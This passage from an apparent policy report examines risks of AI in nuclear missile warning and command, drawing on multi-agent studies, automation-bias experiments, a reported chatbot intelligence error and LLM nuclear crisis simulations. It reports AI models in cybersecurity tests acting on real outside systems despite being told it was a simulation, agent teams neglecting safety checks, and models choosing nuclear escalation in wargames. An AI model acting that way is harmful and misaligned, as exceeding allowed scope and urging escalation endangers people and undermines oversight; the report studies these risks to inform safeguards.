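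Copies of one model are an even weaker check. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide jobs between services. Groups did worse when every agent received the same random number than when the numbers differed, though the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. In a traffic task in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning pushed the AI agents toward the same poor choice. None of them averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of 240 people did. With a different message, copies of the same model spread out fairly evenly, so identical models do not always act alike.

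In June 1980, officers doubted the warning partly because screens at different command posts showed different numbers. If command posts ran copies of the same AI model on the same data, their screens would probably show the same numbers whether the warning was true or false, so officers could no longer use a mismatch as a sign of a false warning.

### When AI systems interact

Shanahan expects that as militaries connect more AI systems, small errors will spread and have disproportionately large effects. Perrow's theory would predict the same. Recent experiments with AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own, provide some evidence, though none involved missile warning.

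*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had chosen the data so that no program could do both. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models and tested the programs on 100 patient records.

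The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. The models ranked differently on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make teams safer or less safe, and a good result on one task did not predict the result on the other.

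The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

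The sepsis result is evidence that a team can make a system less safe even when all its members share a goal, but it is not evidence of more false alarms, because the teams' programs erred by treating too few patients. In missile warning, the equivalent would be more missed attacks and probably fewer false warnings. The more general lesson is that the balance between the two kinds of error shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. The study used models from one company and goals that conflicted by design, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other systems.

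*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, included OpenAI models and covered 12 tasks. Teams of agents achieved more of the business goals than individual agents did but followed ethical guidelines less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a task tended to overlook limits that applied to the whole task.

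Larger teams can also fail through inaction. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested 77 scenarios in which agents served different users who shared a resource. When the shared resource was a computing budget, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for one model, and from 82% to 25% for another. Better instructions could remove the disadvantage. In a clinic-scheduling setting, they raised one model's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single coordinating agent achieved without those instructions.

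The way agents are connected affects how errors spread, as does the size of the group. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the first of a group of connected agents and measured how many others adopted it. In a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. An agent with several misinformed neighbors is at greater risk because it receives the error repeatedly. For example, if each of three neighbors had an independent 20% chance of passing the error on, the agent would have a 49% chance of adopting it. The experiment did not measure how often errors arise.

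The broadest comparison gives the least support to the idea that interaction generally multiplies failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work, but these figures come from an analysis of the agents' working records and reflect extra work caused by poor coordination. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order.

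In missile warning, several programs can examine separate sensors in parallel, but detection, tracking, assessment and reporting must happen in order, and an early error can affect every later step. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a central check and clear responsibility than for any prediction about the number of false warnings.

AI systems can also misjudge whether their surroundings are real. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models whose instructions described a simulation acted on real outside systems. NORAD had the opposite problem in November 1979, when simulated data reached live screens.

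These interactions are most likely to appear first outside the formal warning system. Scharre and Depp's account suggests that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster in intelligence analysis than in nuclear operations. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know when AI has shaped the information they receive. An intelligence report of unusual missile activity and a separate assessment of satellite data could depend on the same AI model. Officers who did not know this might count them as two independent signs of attack.

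## Whether people still catch the machine's errors

People caught every false warning in the public record before it led to a launch. Changes in how well people check the machines could therefore matter as much as changes in the machines' error rate. Officers may come to trust a system that is nearly always right, and AI may shape the reports they read without their knowing.

### What it takes to reject a warning

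To reject a false warning, an officer needs evidence that does not depend on whatever produced the warning. In June 1980 officers could check the sensors, which had detected nothing. The officer also needs time to examine the evidence. The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute, and little to go on besides the Patriot's own information. It helps to know how the system tends to fail, as Petrov did in 1983 after weeks of debugging its main computer. The organization must also permit doubt. Podvig's complaint about the reliance on checklists in June 1980 suggests that an organization can leave little room for doubt even when everyone suspects an error.

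AI could make it easier to catch errors in some ways and harder in others. Faster analysis leaves more time for checking. But if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the radar no longer provides independent evidence. It is also harder for operators to learn how a neural network fails than how a fixed rule does. Pledges to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons don't ensure that the person deciding has the time and evidence to decide well.

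### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong output, such as when an officer passes on a false attack warning because the software rated it as certain. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses something the machine has not flagged, such as a broken sensor that set off no alarm. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment.

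Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten partly hidden images. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

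People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These rates include cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If the advice was right half the time, those were about half of all cases, so participants who disagreed with the AI probably gave way a third to a half of the time.

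Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by 1.7. Much of the advice was correct, so these figures include cases where people were right to rely on the AI.

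In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is probably no comparable public study of serving warning officers.

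When the AI was wrong about one of the easier images, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and views on it. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to divide by all the trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The higher rates are therefore the better guide to how often people switch to a wrong answer from the AI.

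The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but it is unclear whether training explains it. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully correct for this difference. The cadets also took the test in 2025, when the public had more experience with AI than in 2022, when the civilians took it. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 12%.

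Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%) when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The extra trust is sensible if the description is accurate. But an AI system approved for nuclear warning would presumably have an excellent test record, and officers might then trust it even in situations its testers had not foreseen.

The cadets followed human analysts about as often as they followed the AI, so replacing an analyst with a model may not make officers more credulous. In that case, the important question is whether the analyst or the model is wrong more often.

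Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, because only about half of the trials had correct advice. Real algorithm aversion would matter in nuclear warning if a model correctly identified a false alarm and the officers didn't believe it.

None of this shows how people behave after years with a reliable machine. The cadets typically took 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people miss errors more often when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even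 when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The share of errors that people miss may therefore rise as a system improves.

Reports from recent wars are harder to interpret. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites an Israeli magazine's account of soldiers acting as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza and was reportedly wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the cause was more a rule set by senior officers than the operators' bias. Many people also blamed AI for an American strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school in 2026, but the sources in *Humans —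 not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) disagreed.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In a recent case, people caught an AI error in ordinary intelligence work, outside the nuclear warning system. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

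*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

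The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

This account depends entirely on CNN's sources, and only two of the four described the preparations to board. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion, and China might only have protested a boarding. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system.

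The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command did not immediately respond either. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on CNN, so their articles are not independent confirmation. CNN's account is detailed, plausible and based on several sources, but no official has confirmed it in any of this coverage.

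If the account is right, officials caught the error by checking the evidence behind the report instead of the report itself. They also had far more time than a president would have during an apparent missile attack, because a cargo ship moves slowly and they could postpone boarding it.

Keating points out that it is unclear what prompted the check. If the military always reviews the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though very late. If one official happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended much more on luck.

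The analyst's second use of AI may have made the error harder to notice. Illogical numbers helped officers recognize a fault in June 1980, but this report looked like any other. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis-simulation program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

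In 2025 Shanahan proposed that national security leaders require analysts to disclose explicitly whenever they use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A similar rule for other intelligence reports might have led someone to check the ship's cargo before the aircraft took off. Disclosure would take little effort, though readers might start ignoring the notice if it appeared on every report.

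One case can't show how often such errors happen. The rate depends on how many errors there are and how many AI-assisted reports analysts circulate, and neither number is known. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but any that nobody caught would be missing from the count. Analysts working without AI also write false reports, so finding out whether AI made the problem worse would require error rates for reports written with and without it.

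### AI advisers in a simulated nuclear crisis

The chatbot in the ship case supplied a false fact, but AI could also give leaders dangerous advice when the facts are right. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, examined how three language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises. The models played opposing national leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

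| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Cause of all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | None occurred |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) | The model's choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games) | The game's accident rule |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to test any AI adviser under time pressure, because a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious in a nuclear alert.

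The accident rule occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, although some of the paper's footnotes list them as the model's own choice. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini did choose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

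A model's advice to attack makes an unintended launch more likely if the president is responding to a false warning that nobody has caught. If the president understands the situation correctly and follows the advice, the launch is intentional, however bad the advice was.

The two problems can also combine. GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions when the accident rule pushed it to all-out war. An accident during a diplomatic protest would probably have done less damage.

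The study is weak evidence about how AI advice would affect a real leader. The models made the decisions themselves, with no person to overrule them. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged aggression. Payne had no human players for comparison, though the paper cites earlier work in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Newer models may behave differently.

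The models' explanations may matter as much as their choices. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A leader who read only that explanation might not realize how extreme the proposal was.

### How fewer false warnings can lead to more uncaught ones

As in the earlier made-up example, an AI filter can cut false warnings by 90% and still double the number that nobody catches, if the share that people miss rises from 0.1% to 2%. With ten false warnings a year before the filter and one a year after it, uncaught warnings would rise from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. The result depends heavily on how much the missed share rises:

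| Share missed after the filter arrives | Uncaught warnings per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 1% | 0.01 | 100 years, as before |
| 2% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 5% | 0.05 | 20 years |

If a filter cuts false warnings by a factor of ten, the number that people fail to catch rises only if the share they miss grows more than tenfold.

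The missed share can rise even if people are just as careful as before, so a higher share is not enough to prove automation bias. Suppose people always catch nine of the original ten warnings but miss the tenth, which is harder, 1% of the time. They then miss 0.1% of warnings overall. If the filter removes the nine easy warnings, the missed share rises to 1%, but the number of uncaught warnings stays at 0.01 a year. Only the further rise from 1% to 2% would come from people becoming less careful or less skilled.

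Lack of practice could cause that further rise. If five crews split the shifts equally, each crew deals with a false warning about every six months under the old system and every five years under the new one. Many officers would leave the job without seeing one. Exercises could replace some of the lost experience, but only if they include the kinds of error the filter lets through.

The West Point experiment doesn't provide the missing number, but it shows why independence among the checkers matters. If three officers each had an independent 8.3% chance of accepting a machine's error, all three would accept it about 0.06% of the time. If the second and third deferred to the first, the figure would stay at 8.3%. A system with several human checks could therefore still miss 2% of the machine's errors if those checks are not fully independent.

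### Can AI help people doubt a warning?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning can accept this arithmetic but deny that people must get worse at catching errors. A model could flag when a signal resembles reflected sunlight, when radar has not confirmed it, or when the training data contained few similar cases. It could also do routine work faster, leaving officers more time to investigate.

The system's design would matter a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In both aircraft experiments, people had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A warning system could require the same of its officers. If it displayed its assessment first, they might be less likely to form an independent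 view.

Training may also help. Among participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study who had done poorly during practice, those with the least background in AI used its advice correctly about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

Flagging low-confidence outputs helps only if the model assigns low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and models can assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven, an American military targeting system, after the Iranian school strike so that it would recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This could catch outdated information, but a system that reviews its own evidence may repeat its original mistake.

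Militaries may not use the time that automation saves to check its output. During the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and Kahn and colleagues credit such systems with helping the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. A nuclear warning center has a different job and might use the extra minutes more cautiously. But its procedures would have to reserve that time for checking, because commanders in a crisis will want answers quickly.

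A trial could show whether AI helps warning crews tell false warnings from real attacks. Crews would work through simulated shifts, some with the AI and some without, and face false warnings, including some that the AI confidently judged to be real. Researchers would record how many false warnings each group missed and how long they took to reject the others. The shifts would also have to include simulated attacks, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting every warning.

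If crews using the AI missed none of 300 independent false warnings, their true miss rate would probably be below 1%, the break-even point in the example. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 warnings with no misses. But crews who saw that many false warnings would learn to expect them and be more alert than officers who had gone years without one. Researchers could make the test more realistic by inserting occasional simulated warnings into real shifts, but that would risk repeating the alarm of November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live screens.

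## Assessing an AI component before it enters nuclear command

A government must decide whether to install an AI component before it can know how the component will behave in a nuclear alert. Trials with warning crews can provide some evidence. Assessors also need to know where the component sits in the chain from sensor to launch order, how it could fail, and what would stop a failure from spreading.

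### Where nuclear-armed states use AI

The United States has disclosed the most about its plans. The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM) said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This is little evidence about AI in missile warning, because STRATCOM also plans operations and analyzes intelligence. AI could be integral to that work without being used in the warning chain.

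Sources outside the government make more specific claims. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that simpler forms of AI already operate in early-warning sensors, which it does not name, and may spread to decision support. "Simpler forms of AI" could include software with fixed rules, which would make the memo consistent with Mishra and Reiner's description of missile warning as rule-based.

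Much less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having committed to limit AI and automation in NC3.

| State | Official position | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI is "integral" to STRATCOM's mission, but people must carry out the president's nuclear decisions | Simple AI in warning sensors; nuclear uses have a lower priority than other military uses |
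| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Interest in AI that would make it less likely to miss a disarming attack |
| United Kingdom and France | Commitments to limit AI in NC3 | Little about particular uses |
| Russia | Not among the four states that Schwartz and Horowitz list | Possibly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet launch system |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Not among the four | Too little evidence for a confident inference |

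A lack of evidence does not mean that a state isn't using AI, because governments rarely describe their warning software.

### Ranking uses by how much the machine controls

More than 60 specialists discussed the subject at a meeting in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes their views and sorts the possible uses into eight categories. Four functions cover most of the range of control:

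| Function | Example | What the machine controls | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predicting when a radar part will wear out | When technicians inspect equipment | A sensor is out of service when officers need it |
| Sensor processing | Filtering satellite tracks | What officers see | A false warning or a missed attack |
| Decision support | Rating a warning or drafting options | How leaders understand their choices | Leaders accept a false warning or see no alternative to firing |
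| Launch | Sending an order when sensors meet set conditions | The use of weapons | A launch that nobody can stop |

Participants thought research uses might carry less risk and decision support could carry extreme risk. One panelist also defended the slowness of diplomacy through human channels because it gives governments time to calm a crisis. A tool that speeds up decisions could therefore be dangerous even if its advice is accurate.

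The ranking is only a starting point, since a component with little formal control can still do serious harm. A maintenance program that sent the same faulty update to every radar could disable them all at once. The way a component is used can also change. Officers might begin to rely on a tool designed to sort routine tracks when they judge real threats, and the original assessment would no longer apply.

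### Perimeter and the appeal of automatic launch

Perimeter came close to the far end of this range. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, add that the Soviet Union intended to activate the system only in a crisis.

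On this account a person still made the final decision, but the official would know little more than that there had been an explosion and that Moscow was silent. The accidental explosion of a Soviet weapon near Moscow could have produced both signs. Keeping the system off in peacetime was therefore an important safeguard, though it gave no protection in a crisis. Perimeter may also have made the Soviet Union safer in one respect, because leaders who expect retaliation to follow their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

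Schwartz and Horowitz cite a similar American argument. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system that uses AI, because new missiles leave leaders too little time to respond.

A government might also automate launch to make its threats more believable. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation, but a leader who has handed the decision to a machine cannot back down so easily. The usual comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel.

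Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament later that year. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

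In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share of people who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because one sentence stated outright that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. When the researchers removed that sentence in 2024, people still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

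The members of Parliament put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when the launch was automatic. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine or thought backing down would be easier to justify.

These results are a reason to take the incentive seriously, but not evidence that any government plans to act on it. The scenario also made the threat unusually convincing, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would find it hard to prove that its system was on, and its adversary might suspect a secret override.

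### Placing the component and listing its failures

Suppose a government is considering a model that combines satellite and radar data to estimate, for officers, how likely an event is to be an attack. Assessors would begin by listing all the model's inputs and everyone who would use its output. They would also record what the model would replace. If officers currently compare two displays and would instead see one combined rating, the model would remove a check.

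The list has to extend beyond the formal warning system. Isabelle Williams points out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting can also affect how leaders interpret a warning. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would not have appeared on a diagram of official warning equipment.

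The next step is to list the ways the component could fail, including false warnings, missed attacks and outages. The Federation of American Scientists memo also warns of models that confidently invent information, people who trust them too much, and attackers who corrupt the training data or hijack the software. Invented information matters most for a tool that writes briefings, while corrupted training data could affect any AI component.

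A security weakness can be dangerous even if nobody uses it to create a false warning. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which some teams could exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's NC3. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams chose to launch a nuclear attack, possibly because they expected to prevent retaliation.

### A worked fault tree

A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, assessors multiply their probabilities. If any one failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as each failure is rare. RAND used simple fault trees to describe three paths to inadvertent nuclear conflict, and noted that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk.

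In this example, the unwanted event is a false attack warning that officers accept and pass to the president. Commanders require both the satellite and the radar assessment to indicate an attack. All the figures are invented.

| Path | Starting fault | What else must go wrong | Uncaught warnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | Satellite software wrongly reports an attack (0.2 a year) | Radar software wrongly agrees (1 in 1,000) and officers miss the error (1 in 5) | 0.00004 |
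| Shared AI fault | The combined model wrongly finds an attack in both sets of data (0.01 a year) | Officers miss the error (1 in 5) | 0.002 |
| Display fault | Screens show an attack that no sensor has detected (0.1 a year) | Officers miss the error (1 in 500) | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | 0.00224, or one in about 450 years |

Officers can check the sensors, as they did in June 1980, so they rarely miss a display fault. They more often miss errors that make both kinds of sensor seem to confirm an attack.

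The shared fault accounts for 89% of the total, though it occurs only once a century. Making the satellite software ten times as accurate would reduce the total by less than 2%, while halving the rate of shared faults would reduce it by 45%. Assessors should therefore look for shared faults first, by checking whether the satellite and radar assessments use the same model, training data, clock, power supply or software supplier.

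The rate of shared faults is also the number assessors would know least about. If shared faults could occur anywhere from once in 1,000 years to once in ten years, uncaught warnings could occur anywhere from once in 2,300 years to once in 50 years.

The rate of unintended launches also depends on how likely the president is to order a launch after an uncaught warning. If that chance is 1 in 100, an unintended launch would happen about once in 45,000 years. Every path in the tree includes this step, so halving the chance would halve the risk whatever the other figures are. Giving the president more time could therefore reduce the risk more than improving any of the software.

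In a crisis, several of these numbers would change together. If officers failed to recognize twice as many false warnings and the president was ten times as likely to order a launch, the risk would be 20 times as high during the crisis.

Which fault matters most also depends on policy. If commanders acted on the satellite alone and officers missed one in 20 of its errors, satellite errors would cause 0.01 uncaught warnings a year. The total would be more than five times as high as before, and satellite errors would account for 82% of it.

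### Two published models of accidental war

In her thesis, Marsh found a far larger difference between firing on evidence from one kind of sensor, which she calls "launch on warning", and waiting until two kinds agree, which she calls "launch under attack". Most writers use these terms more broadly.

NORAD's six threat assessment conferences gave Marsh a rate of about one serious false alarm a year. If the president fired on each one, the expected wait for an accidental war under launch on warning would be one year. Under launch under attack, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so Marsh calculated

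525,600 / 27 ≈ 19,467 years

For missiles from submarines, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Marsh treats all these waits as lower bounds.

Marsh was almost certainly right that launch on warning is riskier than launch under attack, which requires more evidence and so makes it harder for a false alarm to lead to war. Marsh's estimate of the difference is much less reliable. If just 1% of serious false alarms misled both kinds of sensor, the expected time before one led to war under launch under attack would fall to about 100 years. The one-year figure for launch on warning is also a poor forecast, since no president is likely to fire on every alarm. Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback, because Marsh found that in a submarine attack the second sensor might not report until the president had no time left to decide.

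Barrett and colleagues built a fuller fault tree for the United States and Russia. They assumed that both countries wait for warnings from two kinds of sensor before acting in calm periods, but may act on one in a crisis. They also included the possibility that one country mistakes a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other, but this added little to the risk.

Their 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published article, estimates the average probability of inadvertent war at 2% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the average falls to 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

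The top of the main range is hard to reconcile with history. At 7% a year, the chance of going 66 years without such a war would be only about 1%. The estimates may be high partly because, for events that have never occurred, the model starts by treating every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the record. If leaders have faced one grave alert without launching, this method gives them on average a one-in-three chance of launching at the next. That seems far too high, but one case is too little evidence to correct it. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model also leaves out many ways a war could start.

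If AI reduced the number of false alarms, the risk of war estimated by the same method would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that such alarms end harmlessly, so the model assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of escalating. This comes from the statistics and doesn't show that officers become careless.

Most of the uncertainty in the model's results came from four inputs: the time available for a decision, the number of serious false alarms, whether an apparent attack comes from land or sea, and the chance that leaders would launch. Only some of these depend on software. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the model's median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%.

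Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks this kind of analysis can reveal paths to nuclear war that people might otherwise overlook, but that applying it in depth to deterrence requires much more research. For now, both models are better suited to comparing policies than to estimating how likely a war is.

### What testing can and cannot show

Suppose a government requires a component to cause fewer than one serious failure in 1,000 years. The calculation that set a ceiling on the launch rate after 66 years without a launch also gives the length of test needed. For 95% confidence, a component that fails once in 1,000 years must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through *T* years without a failure:

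*T* = −ln(0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000 system-years

A single failure during the test would raise the total needed to about 4,700 system-years.

Testers could run 300 copies for ten years, but identical copies would not provide 300 independent tests, just as reactor controllers with the same software would not. Simulation is faster, but simulated years count only if their events resemble real ones. An update can also make earlier results less relevant. If developers change the model every six months, even 300 independent copies would accumulate only 150 system-years on each version.

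It is more practical to test the model and the officers separately than to test them together. If the model makes no more than one false attack call in ten years, and officers miss no more than 1% of them, uncaught calls should occur no more than once in 1,000 years. Supporting these figures would take about 30 failure-free system-years for the model and 300 trials with officers without a miss, whereas testing the combined system would take about 3,000 failure-free years. Separate testing works only if the officers' trials use the kinds of error the model actually makes.

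Testing can rule out a bad component much more easily than it can prove a good one safe enough. It can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as a model that becomes overconfident when one sensor fails.

### Recording near misses and planning for removal

A government could first run the model in the background, with its output going to analysts instead of the officers on duty. The analysts would log every false attack warning, every real launch the model missed and every disagreement with the existing software. They would also count the events the model assessed so that they could calculate its error rate. Once officers began using the model, the analysts would also need to log each time an officer rejected its advice, whether or not the officer was right.

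The Federation of American Scientists roundtable report recommends incident reporting that connects the government, AI developers, national laboratories and military operators. When a model causes an incident, its developers may be the only people who can tell whether other versions have the same fault, but secrecy could prevent them from learning about the incident. Giving security clearances to a small group of engineers at each supplier might solve part of this problem.

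Before anyone depends on the component, the government should decide what would justify removing it. If tests suggest a rate of 0.1 false attack calls a year, the chance of two or more in a given year is less than 0.5%, so a second false call within a year would be good grounds for removing the component. A single false call that misled both sensor assessments might be enough. A new kind of missile absent from the training data would at least require new tests.

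An AI component can be removed only if the old system still works and crews still know how to use it. To stay in practice, crews would need regular shifts without the component. Otherwise, commanders might keep it even if they knew it was faulty, because they could no longer manage without it.

### Which safeguard prevents which failure

Several proposed or existing safeguards address different parts of the problem:

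| Safeguard | Failure it could prevent | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists risk framework | Installing a model that is unreliable, encourages too much trust or is easy to attack | Faults that appear only in conditions nobody tested |
| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden connections between systems, and risks that build up after installation | Faults that arise between reviews |
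| Risk-informed regulation | Approval without enough evidence, or effort wasted on minor faults | Faults missing from the risk estimate |
| Human-control pledges and US law | A machine launching without a human decision | A valid order based on a false warning |

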